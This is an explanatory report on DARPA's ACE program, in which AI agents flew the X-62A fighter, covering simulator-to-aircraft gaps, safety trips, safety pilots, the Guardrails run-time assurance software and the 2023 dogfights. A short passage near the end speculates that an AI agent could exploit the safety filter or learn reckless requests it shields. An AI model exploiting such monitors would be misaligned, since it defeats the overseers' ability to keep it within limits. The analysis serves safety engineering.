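The shortage of aircraft has since eased. DARPA (2026) announced in July that the VENOM program had converted a group of standard F-16s so that pilots can switch between human and AI control. This is close to what Javorsek had asked for, though on a smaller scale. Patrick Highland, who led the nine-pilot experiment, is taking over the DARPA program that will use these aircraft. The program focuses on combat beyond visual range, where pilots can't check on the agent by looking out of the window. They may have to monitor it on the same screens they use for the battle-management task, so researchers will need another way to tell the two activities apart.

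## The first AI flights on the X-62A, December 2022

In December 2022, ACE's AI agents flew the X-62A, a full-size fighter, from Edwards Air Force Base with a safety pilot on board. The agents controlled the jet directly, whereas in the earlier L-29 flights over Iowa a person had worked the controls for them. The opponents and weapons were simulated, so the flights mainly tested whether an agent trained in a simulator could handle a real jet.

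### Twelve flights for two programs

ACE shared the aircraft with Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) program. AFRL counts 12 flights between December 1 and 16. ACE's agents dogfought simulated aircraft controlled by other AI agents, while AACO's agents fought one-on-one beyond visual range against a simulated adversary. AACO also tested basic flying and navigation, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI*.

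EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL supplied ACE's agents. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. Ryan Hefron, ACE's program manager, said in DARPA's announcement that each flight included many test points, with varied starting conditions, adversaries and simulated weapons.

The published dates and counts don't quite agree. Breaking Defense reports that an AI first flew the jet on December 9, after a delay from December 1 that the base didn't explain. The X-62A could fly twice a day, so twelve flights in the remaining eight days were possible. But AACO's manager, Terry Wilson, put the totals on December 16 at about eight flights for ACE and about six for AACO, or about 14 in all. A flight that carried agents from both programs might have been counted twice.

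The sources are also unclear about the flight hours. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) says an AI agent flew the jet for "more than 17 hours" and then refers to a single "17-plus hour flight". Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, writes of a 17-hour period. Hefron said in Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet* that each ACE flight lasted about an hour and a half. Twelve such flights would take 18 hours, so the 17 hours are almost certainly the total for the campaign.

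The agents probably had control for much less than 17 hours, because a pilot flew the jet to each starting point and the crews spent part of each flight checking the system. If ACE made eight flights, it had about 12 hours in the air, or three hours for each developer, including the time when the agents were not in control. That was enough to expose a serious fault in an agent but far too little to measure its reliability.

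Simulated opponents removed the risk of a collision and made the results easier to interpret. An agent still received its opponent's exact position, as it had in training, so any new problem probably came from the real jet, the air around it or the connection between the agent and the aircraft.

In August 2022, AFRL's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development* gave the goal of flying the X-62A alongside an uncrewed aircraft by that fall, with both using realistic sensors. The accounts of the December flights do not mention a second aircraft or realistic sensors.

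### From the agent to the control surfaces

At the start of each test, a pilot flew the jet to the planned altitude and speed and engaged the aircraft's simulation system. The person in the front seat loaded an agent from a tablet, and pressing a button in the cockpit then gave the agent control.

Two pieces of software connected the agent to the jet. Lockheed Martin built the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS), which hosted the agents and passed them the aircraft's measured state. Johns Hopkins APL wrote the ACE Distributed Operations Manager, which let agents from different teams use the same aircraft. APL also developed the simulated weapons and put the training rules into software. Mike Avera, the laboratory's technical lead for ACE, said the agents couldn't fly the X-62A without this framework.

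According to Search, ACE's agents commanded the stick, rudder and throttle. Other software then turned those commands into movements of the control surfaces. The clearest public description of this step comes from tests in September 2024, in which Singletary and colleagues used safety software to supervise a human pilot's commands. Their software produced a roll rate and a load factor, the number of g the aircraft should pull. The roll rate went directly to the lower layers of the control system, while SACS first converted the load factor into a pitch rate. The lower layers then calculated how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

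The conversion depends on speed. For an aircraft in level flight with its wings level, the equation of motion that Singletary and colleagues used gives

pitch rate = g(n − 1)/V,

where n is the load factor, V is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 5 g pull requires a pitch rate of about 9 degrees per second at 500 knots but about 12 at 350 knots. An agent that asks for 5 g can leave this difference to the software below it.

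The "simulation" in SACS's name is a mathematical model of an aircraft that runs on board the X-62A, in a simulation system that Calspan built. When SACS sends a command, an algorithm from Lockheed Martin works out how the modeled aircraft would respond and makes the real jet move in the same way.

In December the X-62A, itself an F-16, used a model of an F-16. Chris Cotting, research director of the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that this removed the quirks of the individual jet. It may also have made the agents' task easier. If the model on board resembled the one the agents had trained with, the X-62A could have corrected some differences between simulator and aircraft before they affected an agent. It could not have corrected them all, because software can't increase an engine's maximum thrust. An ordinary F-16 has no system for making these corrections, so good results on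 the X-62A don't guarantee equally good results on other aircraft.

All of this runs alongside the F-16's original flight control computer, as Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* explains. A safety trip or the pilot can therefore disconnect the experimental software and return the jet to its normal controls.

### Why an agent can fail in flight

No simulator models an aircraft exactly, and small errors can add up over a fight. Suppose the simulator underestimates drag in a hard turn by 5 percent of the aircraft's weight. The real jet then loses about one knot more per second than the simulated one, and after 20 seconds of turning it is about 19 knots slower. Training can make the problem worse by rewarding maneuvers that work only because the simulator is wrong.

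Delays are another cause, because it takes time to measure the aircraft's state, pass it to the agent, calculate a command and move the control surfaces. If an opponent is crossing the agent's view at 10 degrees per second, information that is a tenth of a second old puts the aim off by 1 degree, which is the distance from the center to the edge of the AlphaDogfight gun cone. An agent can learn to aim ahead if it trains with the same delay, but one that trained without it may correct too late, overshoot and then correct too late in the other direction.

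The 2024 tests show a small effect of this kind on the X-62A itself. With no AI agent involved, Singletary and colleagues capped the commanded load at 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. In their simplified model of the jet, the cap guaranteed that the load stayed within the limit, but the real jet briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g. They attributed the excess, which was harmless, to the lag between a command and the aircraft's response.

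The AlphaDogfight agents trained on perfect data, but a real jet's instruments measure its motion with small, constantly changing errors, known as sensor noise. An agent that has learned to react to tiny changes may also react to these errors, making its commands jerky.

How often the agent issues commands also matters. Suppose an agent has learned to roll by giving a full command for a single step of 0.02 seconds. At a roll rate of 200 degrees per second, this rolls the aircraft 4 degrees. If the real system accepts a new command only every 0.1 seconds, the same command rolls it 20 degrees.

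A jet may also get into a situation that was not covered in the agent's training. Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, asked in Popular Science whether an agent could recover from a stall or a malfunction, which he thought a person might handle more easily. The December flights were not meant to test this.

### What officials disclosed

Hefron said the ACE team "didn't run into any major issues" but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He had sent Breaking Defense nearly the same statement on December 17, and DARPA repeated it in February 2023. DefenseScoop's *AI agents take control of modified F-16 fighter jet* (2023) noted that the agency disclosed nothing more about the differences.

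The public therefore doesn't know whether the agents aimed worse, flew less smoothly or lost fights they would have won in simulation. DARPA also published no scores for the simulated fights. The flights provide little evidence of how well the agents fought, but they established that several independently developed agents could control a real fighter through close-range combat maneuvers, which Hefron said no AI had done before.

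### Randomized simulation

One remedy is domain randomization, in which developers vary quantities such as mass, drag, thrust and delay from one simulated training run to the next. The agent has to learn behavior that works across the whole range of values. If the real aircraft falls within that range, the agent should be able to fly it. The drawback is that the agent may fly the real aircraft more cautiously than necessary.

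*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) shows both effects in small racing quadcopters. Each trained network made three 12-second flights through a course of gates, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. The real drones performed better as the developers reduced the randomization from 30 to 10 percent, but missed the gates with no randomization. The gap between simulated and real scores kept widening as randomization fell, so the setting with the best flying did not have the smallest gap.

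Developers can also put realistic faults into the simulator. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a small camera-guided drone with simulated image noise, late detections and slow control surfaces. At 150 meters, the simulated camera detected its target in only about 40 percent of frames. The trained network later intercepted maneuvering drones in real flight.

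No ACE developer appears to have published an account of using domain randomization for the December agents. Aerospace America describes its use in a later project on the X-62A, in which agents moved through simulators of increasing fidelity before they flew.

### Higher-level commands

The network that van Hamersveld and colleagues trained moved the drone's control surfaces directly. This would be much harder on an F-16, whose designers made it unstable so it would maneuver better. Without constant corrections from its flight control system, the jet would not return to steady flight after a disturbance. Search thinks an agent would be unlikely to succeed by controlling the surfaces itself.

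Alternatively, the agent can command a result, such as a load factor, roll rate or heading, and let a conventional controller achieve it. The agent then has less to learn about the particular aircraft, and engineers can tune the controller separately. However, the agent has less freedom, because it can do only what the controller allows.

ACE's agents had some of this protection, because a stick command in an F-16 is only a request to the flight control system. The 2024 safety tests included load factor and roll rate commands, but it is unclear from public accounts whether any ACE agent used commands of that kind.

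This approach still depends on having the right controller. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, tested this only in simulated missile fights beyond visual range, with no data from the X-62A. Their agent decided when to fire and chose changes in heading, altitude and speed, which a controller turned into control-surface and throttle commands. They trained one agent only on the F-16 and another on five types of aircraft, then flew both in all five, with 960 fights for each combination of aircraft and controller settings.

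| Aircraft flown | Trained on F-16 only, F-16 controller settings | Trained on F-16 only, settings for the aircraft flown | Trained on all five aircraft, F-16 controller settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 53.13% | 52.81% | 65.63% |
| F-15 | 24.90% | 47.40% | 35.71% |
| F/A-18 | 1.88% | 22.00% | 0.78% |
| F-22 | 0.00% | 80.11% | 0.34% |
| F-4N | 26.04% | 32.47% | 44.68% |

Against a fixed rule-based opponent, the agent trained on the F-16 won about 53 percent of its fights in that aircraft. In the F-22, it won none when the controller kept its F-16 settings, but 80 percent with the F-22's own settings and no retraining. The agent's tactics were usable in the F-22, but the controller couldn't carry them out with F-16 settings.

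Varied training can make an agent more adaptable, but training on all five aircraft did not make up for a badly matched controller. The agent trained this way won 77 percent of its F-22 fights with the correct controller settings and almost none with the F-16's.

A real F-16 differs far less from a good F-16 simulator than from an F-22, so these figures exaggerate the problem ACE faced. Sun and Tan also recovered only combined results from an older experiment, and repeating the training might give different percentages. The drop from 80 percent to zero is too large for either limitation to matter much.

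### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

Before an agent flies, engineers can run it on the aircraft's real computers and simulate everything else. Such hardware-in-the-loop tests reveal delays, mismatched units and commands that arrive at the wrong rate, but not errors in the simulator's aerodynamics, because the simulated aircraft still behaves as its programmers expected.

ACE's teams used this remedy. Search describes software-only tests, then hardware-in-the-loop tests, then flight, and Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the same order for the company's own agents. Cotting told Breaking Defense that the X-62A could also serve as its own ground simulator. When the publication visited on November 30, both teams were in the hangar while the aircraft completed its ground tests.

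### Retraining between flights

Engineers can use flight data to find errors in the simulator, then correct it or retrain the agent. Shield AI calls this "fly-fix-fly" and says its engineers refined their agents from one flight to the next. One of the company's main lessons from the X-62A was that simulation doesn't exactly match real flight.

Shield AI gives the example of an agent that closed too aggressively for a gun shot during early test flights. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limited its closing speed according to the distance to its opponent, and engineers added this limit to the training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures. Part of the original fault may have come from the agent's goals rather than an inaccurate flight model, since an agent trained in a perfect simulator will still fly too close if its reward encourages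 that. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the scoring had rewarded Falco for attacking at very close range.

Engineers could change the X-62A's software quickly. On December 9 the jet took off with a completely different AI less than two hours after the first AI flight. AFRL reports that engineers switched between the programs' software in minutes, and an AACO official said the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Hatch (2023) reports in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* that the shortest turnaround for flying an updated agent was 14 hours. Over the 21 flights that Kohler describes, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

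Fourteen hours is enough time to adjust an agent but not to develop one. Search writes that preparing an agent for ACE could take years. A team from the Air Force's AI partnership with MIT, which joined the program in 2022, was unusually fast and had a new type of network ready for live flight within six months.

Developers can normally make such rapid changes only if the aircraft's safety doesn't depend on the new code. According to The Air Current, the X-62A's safety trips monitor more than 200 limits, and the Test Pilot School left that system unchanged when it added the AI hardware. Engineers could therefore load an agent they had altered the night before without proving that it would always fly safely.

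Frequent updates make the agents harder to evaluate, because each change can introduce a new fault and flights of an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one. Each ACE developer had perhaps three hours in the air in December, possibly with several versions of each agent, so the campaign was much better suited to finding problems than to showing how often they would occur.

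## Safety pilots, automatic limits and stepwise testing on the X-62A

Nobody could prove that ACE's agents were safe, and engineers sometimes changed them overnight. The Test Pilot School could still let them fly the X-62A because the aircraft had protections that worked even when an agent behaved unsafely. The agents were trained to respect certain limits, automatic safety trips could disconnect them, and a safety pilot could take over. The pilots followed air combat training rules on when to stop a fight. The school also increased the risk in steps, so the agents flew the jet against simulated opponents before they faced a real one.

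### Limits in the agent and its software

ACE's developers first trained the agents to win in simulations that had no rule against overloading the jet's structure, and added one before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The team also trained them to stay within the flight envelope, avoid the ground and other aircraft, obey combat training rules and keep a clear line of fire, according to a Defense Department update reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The department said the team did this "in advance of formal verification methods", so the team could only test the agents and look for violations.

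Shield AI aimed for "near-zero" safety violations, which allows for a few. An agent that breaks a rule in one fight out of 1,000 will complete most test campaigns without a violation, but it has almost a 10 percent chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 fights.

Before a flight in May 2024, Johns Hopkins APL also monitored the training rules in the software that connected the agents to the jet, to catch problems in advance. The laboratory hasn't said whether this software could block a dangerous command or only report it.

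### A safety trip, step by step

The safety trips date from the 1990s and don't depend on the agent. The Air Force has not published the full list of more than 200 limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what such a system may monitor, including airspeed, roll rate, load factor, angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and the position and speed of each control surface.

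*VISTA*, a presentation on the aircraft (Thurling and Landers, 2001), lists some of the limits that applied with the experimental system engaged: a maximum speed of 440 knots, a maximum angle of attack of 16 degrees, and a load between −2.44 and +6.8 g. These values may have changed since then.

If an agent chasing an opponent pulls too hard and the load approaches 6.8 g, the monitoring system disconnects the experimental software, including the model of the aircraft that the X-62A has been imitating. The jet returns to the ordinary F-16 flight controls, which steady it, and the safety pilot takes over.

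Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot for ACE. He told The Air Current that the experience of a trip is "disconcerting" and that "you have to almost take a breath for a second". Things still seem to be going wrong at first, and then they slowly get better. A trip can't instantly undo the agent's actions, because the jet keeps the speed, bank and rotation it had at that moment. If it is rolling at 100 degrees per second and takes a second to stop, it will roll another 50 degrees in that time.

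The system needs a margin because the load can keep rising briefly after a trip. An F-16 can normally pull 9 g, so a trip at 6.8 g leaves 2.2 g. If the load is rising by 4 g per second, it will reach 9 g in just over half a second. A pilot who takes a few tenths of a second to react would have almost no time left to correct the problem, so the first response has to be automatic.

Hobbs and colleagues classify the trips as a switching form of run-time assurance. The system replaces the agent's commands completely, whereas a filter would change them only as much as needed for safety. Switching is simple and effective, but it interrupts the test.

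### The safety pilot

Thurling and Landers describe a cockpit layout in which the pilot in command sits in the back with all the primary aircraft controls and the "customer" sits in front. Hobbs and colleagues planned a test for the X-62A or a Learjet in which the safety pilot flies to the test area, sets up each test point and watches for problems while the software is in control. A second crew member switches the software on and off. Control room staff or the pilot of the other aircraft can also stop the test.

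The safety pilot has to notice dangers that the trips may miss. The quantities that Hobbs and colleagues list all describe the aircraft itself, not its distance from another aircraft, so an agent could fly into its opponent without exceeding any of the limits. In their planned test, separate software would prevent collisions, with the safety pilot as a backup. In Have Raider, a 2015 test on the same aircraft, an automatic system for avoiding midair collisions only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

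Safety pilots find it hard to judge when to take control from the AI in a dogfight, because an unexpected turn may be a good tactic or the start of a serious error. Intervening too early loses the test point, but waiting to find out may leave too little time to recover.

Hobbs and colleagues also list conditions that could impair the pilot, including distraction by the agent's behavior, overload, disorientation and unconsciousness from a hard turn. Because of these conditions, the protections can fail together. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous error in one fight out of 10, the automatic system misses one such error in 1,000, and the pilot misses one in 20. If these failures were independent, all three would happen in one fight out of 200,000. But an agent that suddenly pulls hard could create an emergency and make the pilot black out at the same time. Lost or wrong data about the opponent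 could mislead both the agent and any automatic collision warning. In such cases, multiplying the probabilities underestimates the risk.

Still, a pilot on board is very useful to testers. Thurling and Landers point out that a test with a pilot doesn't need a flight termination system, which destroys or brings down an uncrewed aircraft that is out of control. They also expected that testers could expand the flight envelope and explore failures more aggressively with a pilot there to take over if something went wrong.

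### Training rules and minimum distances

Training rules are meant to prevent collisions by keeping aircraft apart and specifying when pilots must stop. A pilot stops a practice fight by calling "knock it off" on the radio, a procedure covered in the Air Force manual *AFMAN11-214* (2022). A Navy training manual, *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, requires the call after any violation of the training rules. It also requires pilots to keep a 500-foot bubble around their aircraft and always assume that the other pilot can't see them.

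Shield AI's knock-it-off criteria included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The altitude limit was generous. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots can recover within about 2,200 feet, and the ground at Edwards is about 2,300 feet above sea level, so a safety pilot who took over at 10,000 feet would have had several seconds to spare.

The separation limit gives much less protection in a head-on pass. The extra 500 feet beyond the Navy's bubble gives the pilots about six more seconds when one aircraft is closing on another from behind at 50 knots, but less than 0.3 seconds when two approach nose to nose at a combined 1,200 miles per hour.

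Pilots must therefore arrange a safe pass well before they reach the minimum distance. Under the Navy rules, both aircraft in a head-on pass keep to the side on which they are already passing. If it isn't yet clear which side that is, each gives way to the right and the pilots announce their intentions. An agent that changed sides at the last moment to get a better shot would be dangerous even if it was aiming to miss by more than 1,000 feet, because the other pilot might be turning the same way.

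### Why Gray called the flights "low risk"

Gray described the agents as "completely unproven robots", yet he rated every flight test as low risk, meaning that a test point was no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. Risk depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as on how likely it is. An agent that loses control in one test point out of five is unreliable, but if each failure ends in a successful safety trip, the main consequence is a lost test point.

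Several features of VISTA made such failures less harmful. Thurling and Landers said that its experimental computers were not critical to flight safety and that engineers could have a change ready to fly in less than an hour. The school had also long used the aircraft to imitate planes with dangerously poor flying qualities, so its crews had practice taking over from bad control software.

Col. James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, made the same argument. Prince's *The AI Test Force* quotes him as saying that VISTA can test immature software that may perform poorly while its limits keep the aircraft and crew from ever really being at risk. But in The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*, he said the aircraft's safety features had let the team take "elevated technical risk". The statements are compatible if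 he meant the agents could easily fail without hurting anyone.

Gray's comparison is less reassuring for fights against a real aircraft. Valpiani told reporters that dogfighting is "inherently very dangerous" and mentioned dozens of midair collisions in F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades. Normal F-16 flying includes this danger, so an AI dogfight was no riskier only if the agent and its safety pilot together were at least as good as a human pilot at avoiding the other aircraft. If the trips didn't monitor the distance between the aircraft, the rating depended mainly on training, rules and people.

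ACE's flight record was too short to settle the question. The program made 21 test flights without an accident, which is enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of an accident was below about 13 percent per flight. Gray had good reasons for his rating, but they came from the design of the protections and long experience with the aircraft.

### From simulated opponents to nose-to-nose fights

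The stepwise testing began in simulation. Shield AI expected its agents to destroy the opponent in more than 90 percent of fights from an offensive start and to be destroyed in fewer than 10 percent from a defensive start. It also measured how smoothly they flew, how efficiently they used g and how accurately they aimed. Valpiani said live flights began only when simulations showed that the AI was routinely safe.

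These requirements covered both fighting ability and safety. An agent could meet the required kill rates and still be dangerous, as Falco's near-collisions in the AlphaDogfight Trials had shown.

Hobbs and colleagues write that testers like to begin flight tests with a simulated partner, which avoids the cost of a second aircraft and the risk of a collision. The other aircraft can be "live", "virtual" (a person flying a simulator on the ground) or "constructive" (a computer simulation). In each case, the test aircraft receives data about the other aircraft's position, so its software can fly much the same maneuver.

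After ACE's agents flew against simulated opponents, the school moved on to real F-16s in September 2023. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said in The Debrief that the X-62A flew defensive fights first, then offensive and finally nose-to-nose ones.

This order makes sense because the agent gradually got more control over the distance between the aircraft. In a defensive start, the human pilot is behind the X-62A, can see it and break off the attack. In an offensive start, the agent chases and may get too close, but usually at a modest closing speed. At 50 knots of closing speed, the distance shrinks from 3,000 feet to 1,000 feet in about 24 seconds. In a nose-to-nose pass at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, that takes 1.1 seconds.

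| Step | Main new risk | What is known about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fights | None to people or aircraft | Developers added structural limits and training rules |
| Tests with aircraft hardware on the ground | Little | Shield AI's agents first had to behave as expected in simulation |
| X-62A against simulated opponents | The agent controls a real jet | Simulations had to show that it was routinely safe |
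| Defensive start against a real F-16 | Collision, with the human mostly controlling the distance | Earlier flights and simulations had to build confidence; no published threshold |
| Offensive start | The agent controls how fast it closes in | No published threshold |
| Nose-to-nose start | Very little time to prevent a collision | No published threshold |

The missing thresholds matter because buildup works only if testers are willing to stop. They need to predict what the agent will do, compare the prediction with the flight and decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Thurling and Landers wrote that VISTA test plans went to a technical review board and a safety review board, so ACE probably had written criteria of some kind. Without seeing them, outsiders can't tell how strict the process was or how close an agent came to failing it.

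### Javorsek's flowchart for complex systems

Buildup also assumes that behavior changes gradually between test points, which may not be true of a learned agent. If an aircraft flies well at 400 and 420 knots, engineers can usually predict how it will fly at 440. Physical forces tend to change gradually, so a test pilot will often notice a problem before it becomes dangerous. But an agent may suddenly choose a different maneuver when the opponent is 10 feet closer, so good results at earlier test points may be of little help in predicting the next one.

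In his 2022 briefing, Javorsek illustrated this difference with two fighters. The P-38 of the Second World War, which he called complicated, had largely separate subsystems and behaved predictably, so testers could make a prediction, test it and move on. The modern F-35, which he called complex, has interconnected subsystems that require more test points and make a buildup "tricky".

Complicated and complex systems differ partly in how often extreme errors occur. In a complicated system, errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which an error of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 16,000 cases. In a complex system, errors may follow a power law, in which large ones are much more common. For example, an error ten times as large might be only 100 times as rare. If errors follow a power law, a short series of good flights is weak evidence that nothing extreme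 will happen.

Javorsek's flowchart tells testers what to do when they can't predict a system well. They first identify its inputs and the settings that affect its behavior, and then go through these steps:

1. If a model based on physics can predict all the outputs, with at most Gaussian uncertainty, they test the system and calculate the risk from expected values.
2. If it can't, they ask whether they can bound the outputs "with physical certainty". If they can't do that either, they redesign the test or the system until they can.
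3. If the outputs are bounded and at least roughly predictable, they test and base the risk on both the prediction and the bounds.
4. If the outputs are bounded but unpredictable, they can still test, but they base the risk on the bounds alone.

This is close to Gray's reasoning that he didn't need to predict an agent's actions if the safety trips could contain them. Other flight testers reason similarly. *Uncovering the Test Pilots Risk Management Framework*, a study that used interviews, observation and a survey of 49 people, found that test teams calculate probabilities when they know enough to do so, and rely on precautions and experience when a system is too new.

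The flowchart also shows why simulated opponents are valuable. Using them is a redesign of the test that makes a collision with the opponent physically impossible. Against a real F-16, the rules and safety pilots made a collision unlikely but couldn't physically guarantee a minimum distance between the aircraft. Taken literally, Javorsek's second step would have required a further redesign, such as an automatic separation system or a permanent difference in altitude. Testers may reasonably accept less than certainty, since pilots do so whenever they practice dogfighting, but then the safety of the test depends partly on the agent again.

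### The Guardrails flights

Between September 9 and 20, 2024, the school tested a gentler automatic limit called Guardrails. This software, developed by Singletary and colleagues, gradually takes control as an aircraft approaches a limit and gives it back when the danger has passed. The tests covered 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew with Guardrails in these tests, but its developers also intend it for AI agents.

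A minimum altitude alone doesn't tell the software when to act. An aircraft in a steep dive may be 500 feet above the floor and already unable to avoid going through it. Guardrails therefore predicts what would happen if a backup maneuver began immediately, and calculates

h = min{b(x_T), min c(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T}.

Here x_t is the predicted state of the aircraft t seconds into the backup maneuver, and c is its margin to the nearest limit. T is how far ahead the software predicts, and b is zero or more if the aircraft has completed the maneuver by then. The safe set contains every state in which h is at least zero. According to the software's model, the aircraft can complete the backup maneuver from any of these states without breaking a limit.

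The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. At a bank angle φ, a level turn requires a load factor of 1/cos φ and has a radius of

R = V²/(g tan φ).

At 400 knots and 60 degrees of bank, the jet pulls 2 g and turns with a radius of about 8,200 feet, so a 180-degree turn takes 38 seconds. If it is flying directly toward the edge of its permitted area, it has to start turning at least 8,200 feet away, and somewhat earlier to allow time to roll. At 75 degrees of bank, it pulls 3.9 g and the radius shrinks to about 3,800 feet.

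Guardrails combines the pilot's command with the one for the backup turn:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h)).

When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and λ is 1, so the aircraft follows only the backup command. The constant β determines how early Guardrails begins to intervene. Singletary and colleagues did not publish its value, but suppose it is 0.5 per second, with h measured in seconds. Suppose also that the pilot is trying to roll toward the boundary at 40 degrees per second, and the backup command is to roll away at 20.

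| h (seconds) | λ | Combined roll command (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 39.6 toward the boundary |
| 2 | 0.37 | 17.9 toward the boundary |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 6.7 away from it |
| 0 | 1 | 20 away from it |

A larger β would let the pilot fly freely for longer but make the takeover more abrupt.

The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor. The jet stayed within both. In another, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map. Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it, and for about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll toward the boundary without success. The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a load limit, and one of them lasted 10 minutes.

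Singletary and colleagues reported success on all 14 test points, even though the load briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, which should have been impossible under their simplified model. A lower cap on the commanded load or a better model of the jet's response could have prevented the overshoots. They show that a mathematical guarantee about the model may not hold exactly for the aircraft.

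In the altitude test, the jet bounced gently up and down as the pilot pushed toward the floor, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup command. Taking more control from the pilot would have reduced the bouncing, but the developers wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limits. The guardrails also began to act rather far above the floor, which left some of the permitted airspace unused.

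These tests are good evidence that Guardrails can enforce simple limits against a determined pilot, but much weaker evidence that it could supervise an AI in a dogfight. The backup turn assumed that the jet was upright, and the model left out wind. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The developers left protection against collisions with other aircraft to future work.

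An AI agent might also test the software in ways the pilot didn't, for example by reversing its commands many times a second or repeatedly exploiting a small error in the model. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the supervised controller's commands don't jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly, and an agent that switches abruptly between maneuvers might not meet this condition.

In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a similar safety system had already supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school tested "enhanced safety rules" for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user in April 2026. The tests were part of a program called HAVE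 HOLIDAYS, which also put another company's agent on the aircraft. Kohler gives no results and does not say whether the rules ever had to correct that agent.

### What the protections can hide

The X-62A's protections made it reasonable to fly an agent that nobody trusted. A safe flight with those protections doesn't show that the agent would be safe without them, because the safety pilot or an automatic limit may have prevented an accident. The flight is good evidence about the agent only if someone records how often they intervened.

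ACE has published little about safety trips, in which the system automatically disconnects an AI agent at a limit. The program hasn't said how many occurred, which limits caused them or which agents were flying. Kohler reported that the safety pilots did not need their switch during the dogfights, but that switch is separate from the automatic trips. Completing the program safely doesn't show whether an agent stayed well within the limits or had to be disconnected regularly.

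A trip also ends the experiment when it is most informative. If the system disconnects an agent for exceeding 6.8 g, engineers can't tell from the flight whether the agent would have eased off at 7 g or continued until it damaged the jet. They can continue the maneuver in a simulator, but the simulator is least reliable in unusual conditions like these. An F-16 pilot may need all 9 g in combat, and successful flights below 6.8 g are only indirect evidence of how an agent would fly between 6.8 and 9 g.

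Engineers could learn more from a filter such as Guardrails than from a trip if they recorded both what the agent requested and what the aircraft did. A large difference would show that the agent had requested something unsafe, and the test could continue. However, an agent that trains with the filter may learn to make reckless requests because they never have consequences. Hobbs and colleagues planned to test one network trained with run-time assurance and one trained without it, which would help to show whether this happens. They also suggested ending a simulated training run whenever the agent exceeds a trip limit. With a suitable penalty, this could teach the agent to stay away from the limits.

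The difference between a safe test and a safe agent also matters legally. Valpiani said in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) that there was no way to get flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The school could fly its agents under experimental rules on one heavily protected jet, but other aircraft need their own protections. When the Air Force flew AI agents on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, it relied on a "multi-layer safety framework", according to *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, and no pilot was on board to take over if the automatic layers failed.

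## The 2023 dogfights against crewed F-16s

In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots over the desert around Edwards Air Force Base. DARPA kept the fights quiet for seven months, then announced them in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) as the first of their kind. Two days later, on April 19, 2024, ACE's program manager, Ryan Hefron, and the commandant of the Test Pilot School, James Valpiani, took questions from reporters. Most of what the public knows about the fights comes from that briefing and a DARPA video.

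The fights took place over two weeks, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Two pilots sat in the X-62A, monitored its systems and switched between agents to compare them. Their opponents flew ordinary F-16s. Some fights began head-on, and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage. As part of the buildup, the X-62A flew defensively before it attacked. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that students at the school played a major role in designing the tests.

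### How close the aircraft came

Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said in the video that the jets got "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour" in the nose-to-nose fights. She didn't say whether that was each jet's speed or their closing speed. Defense News wrote that the jets flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gave their speed as Mach 2.

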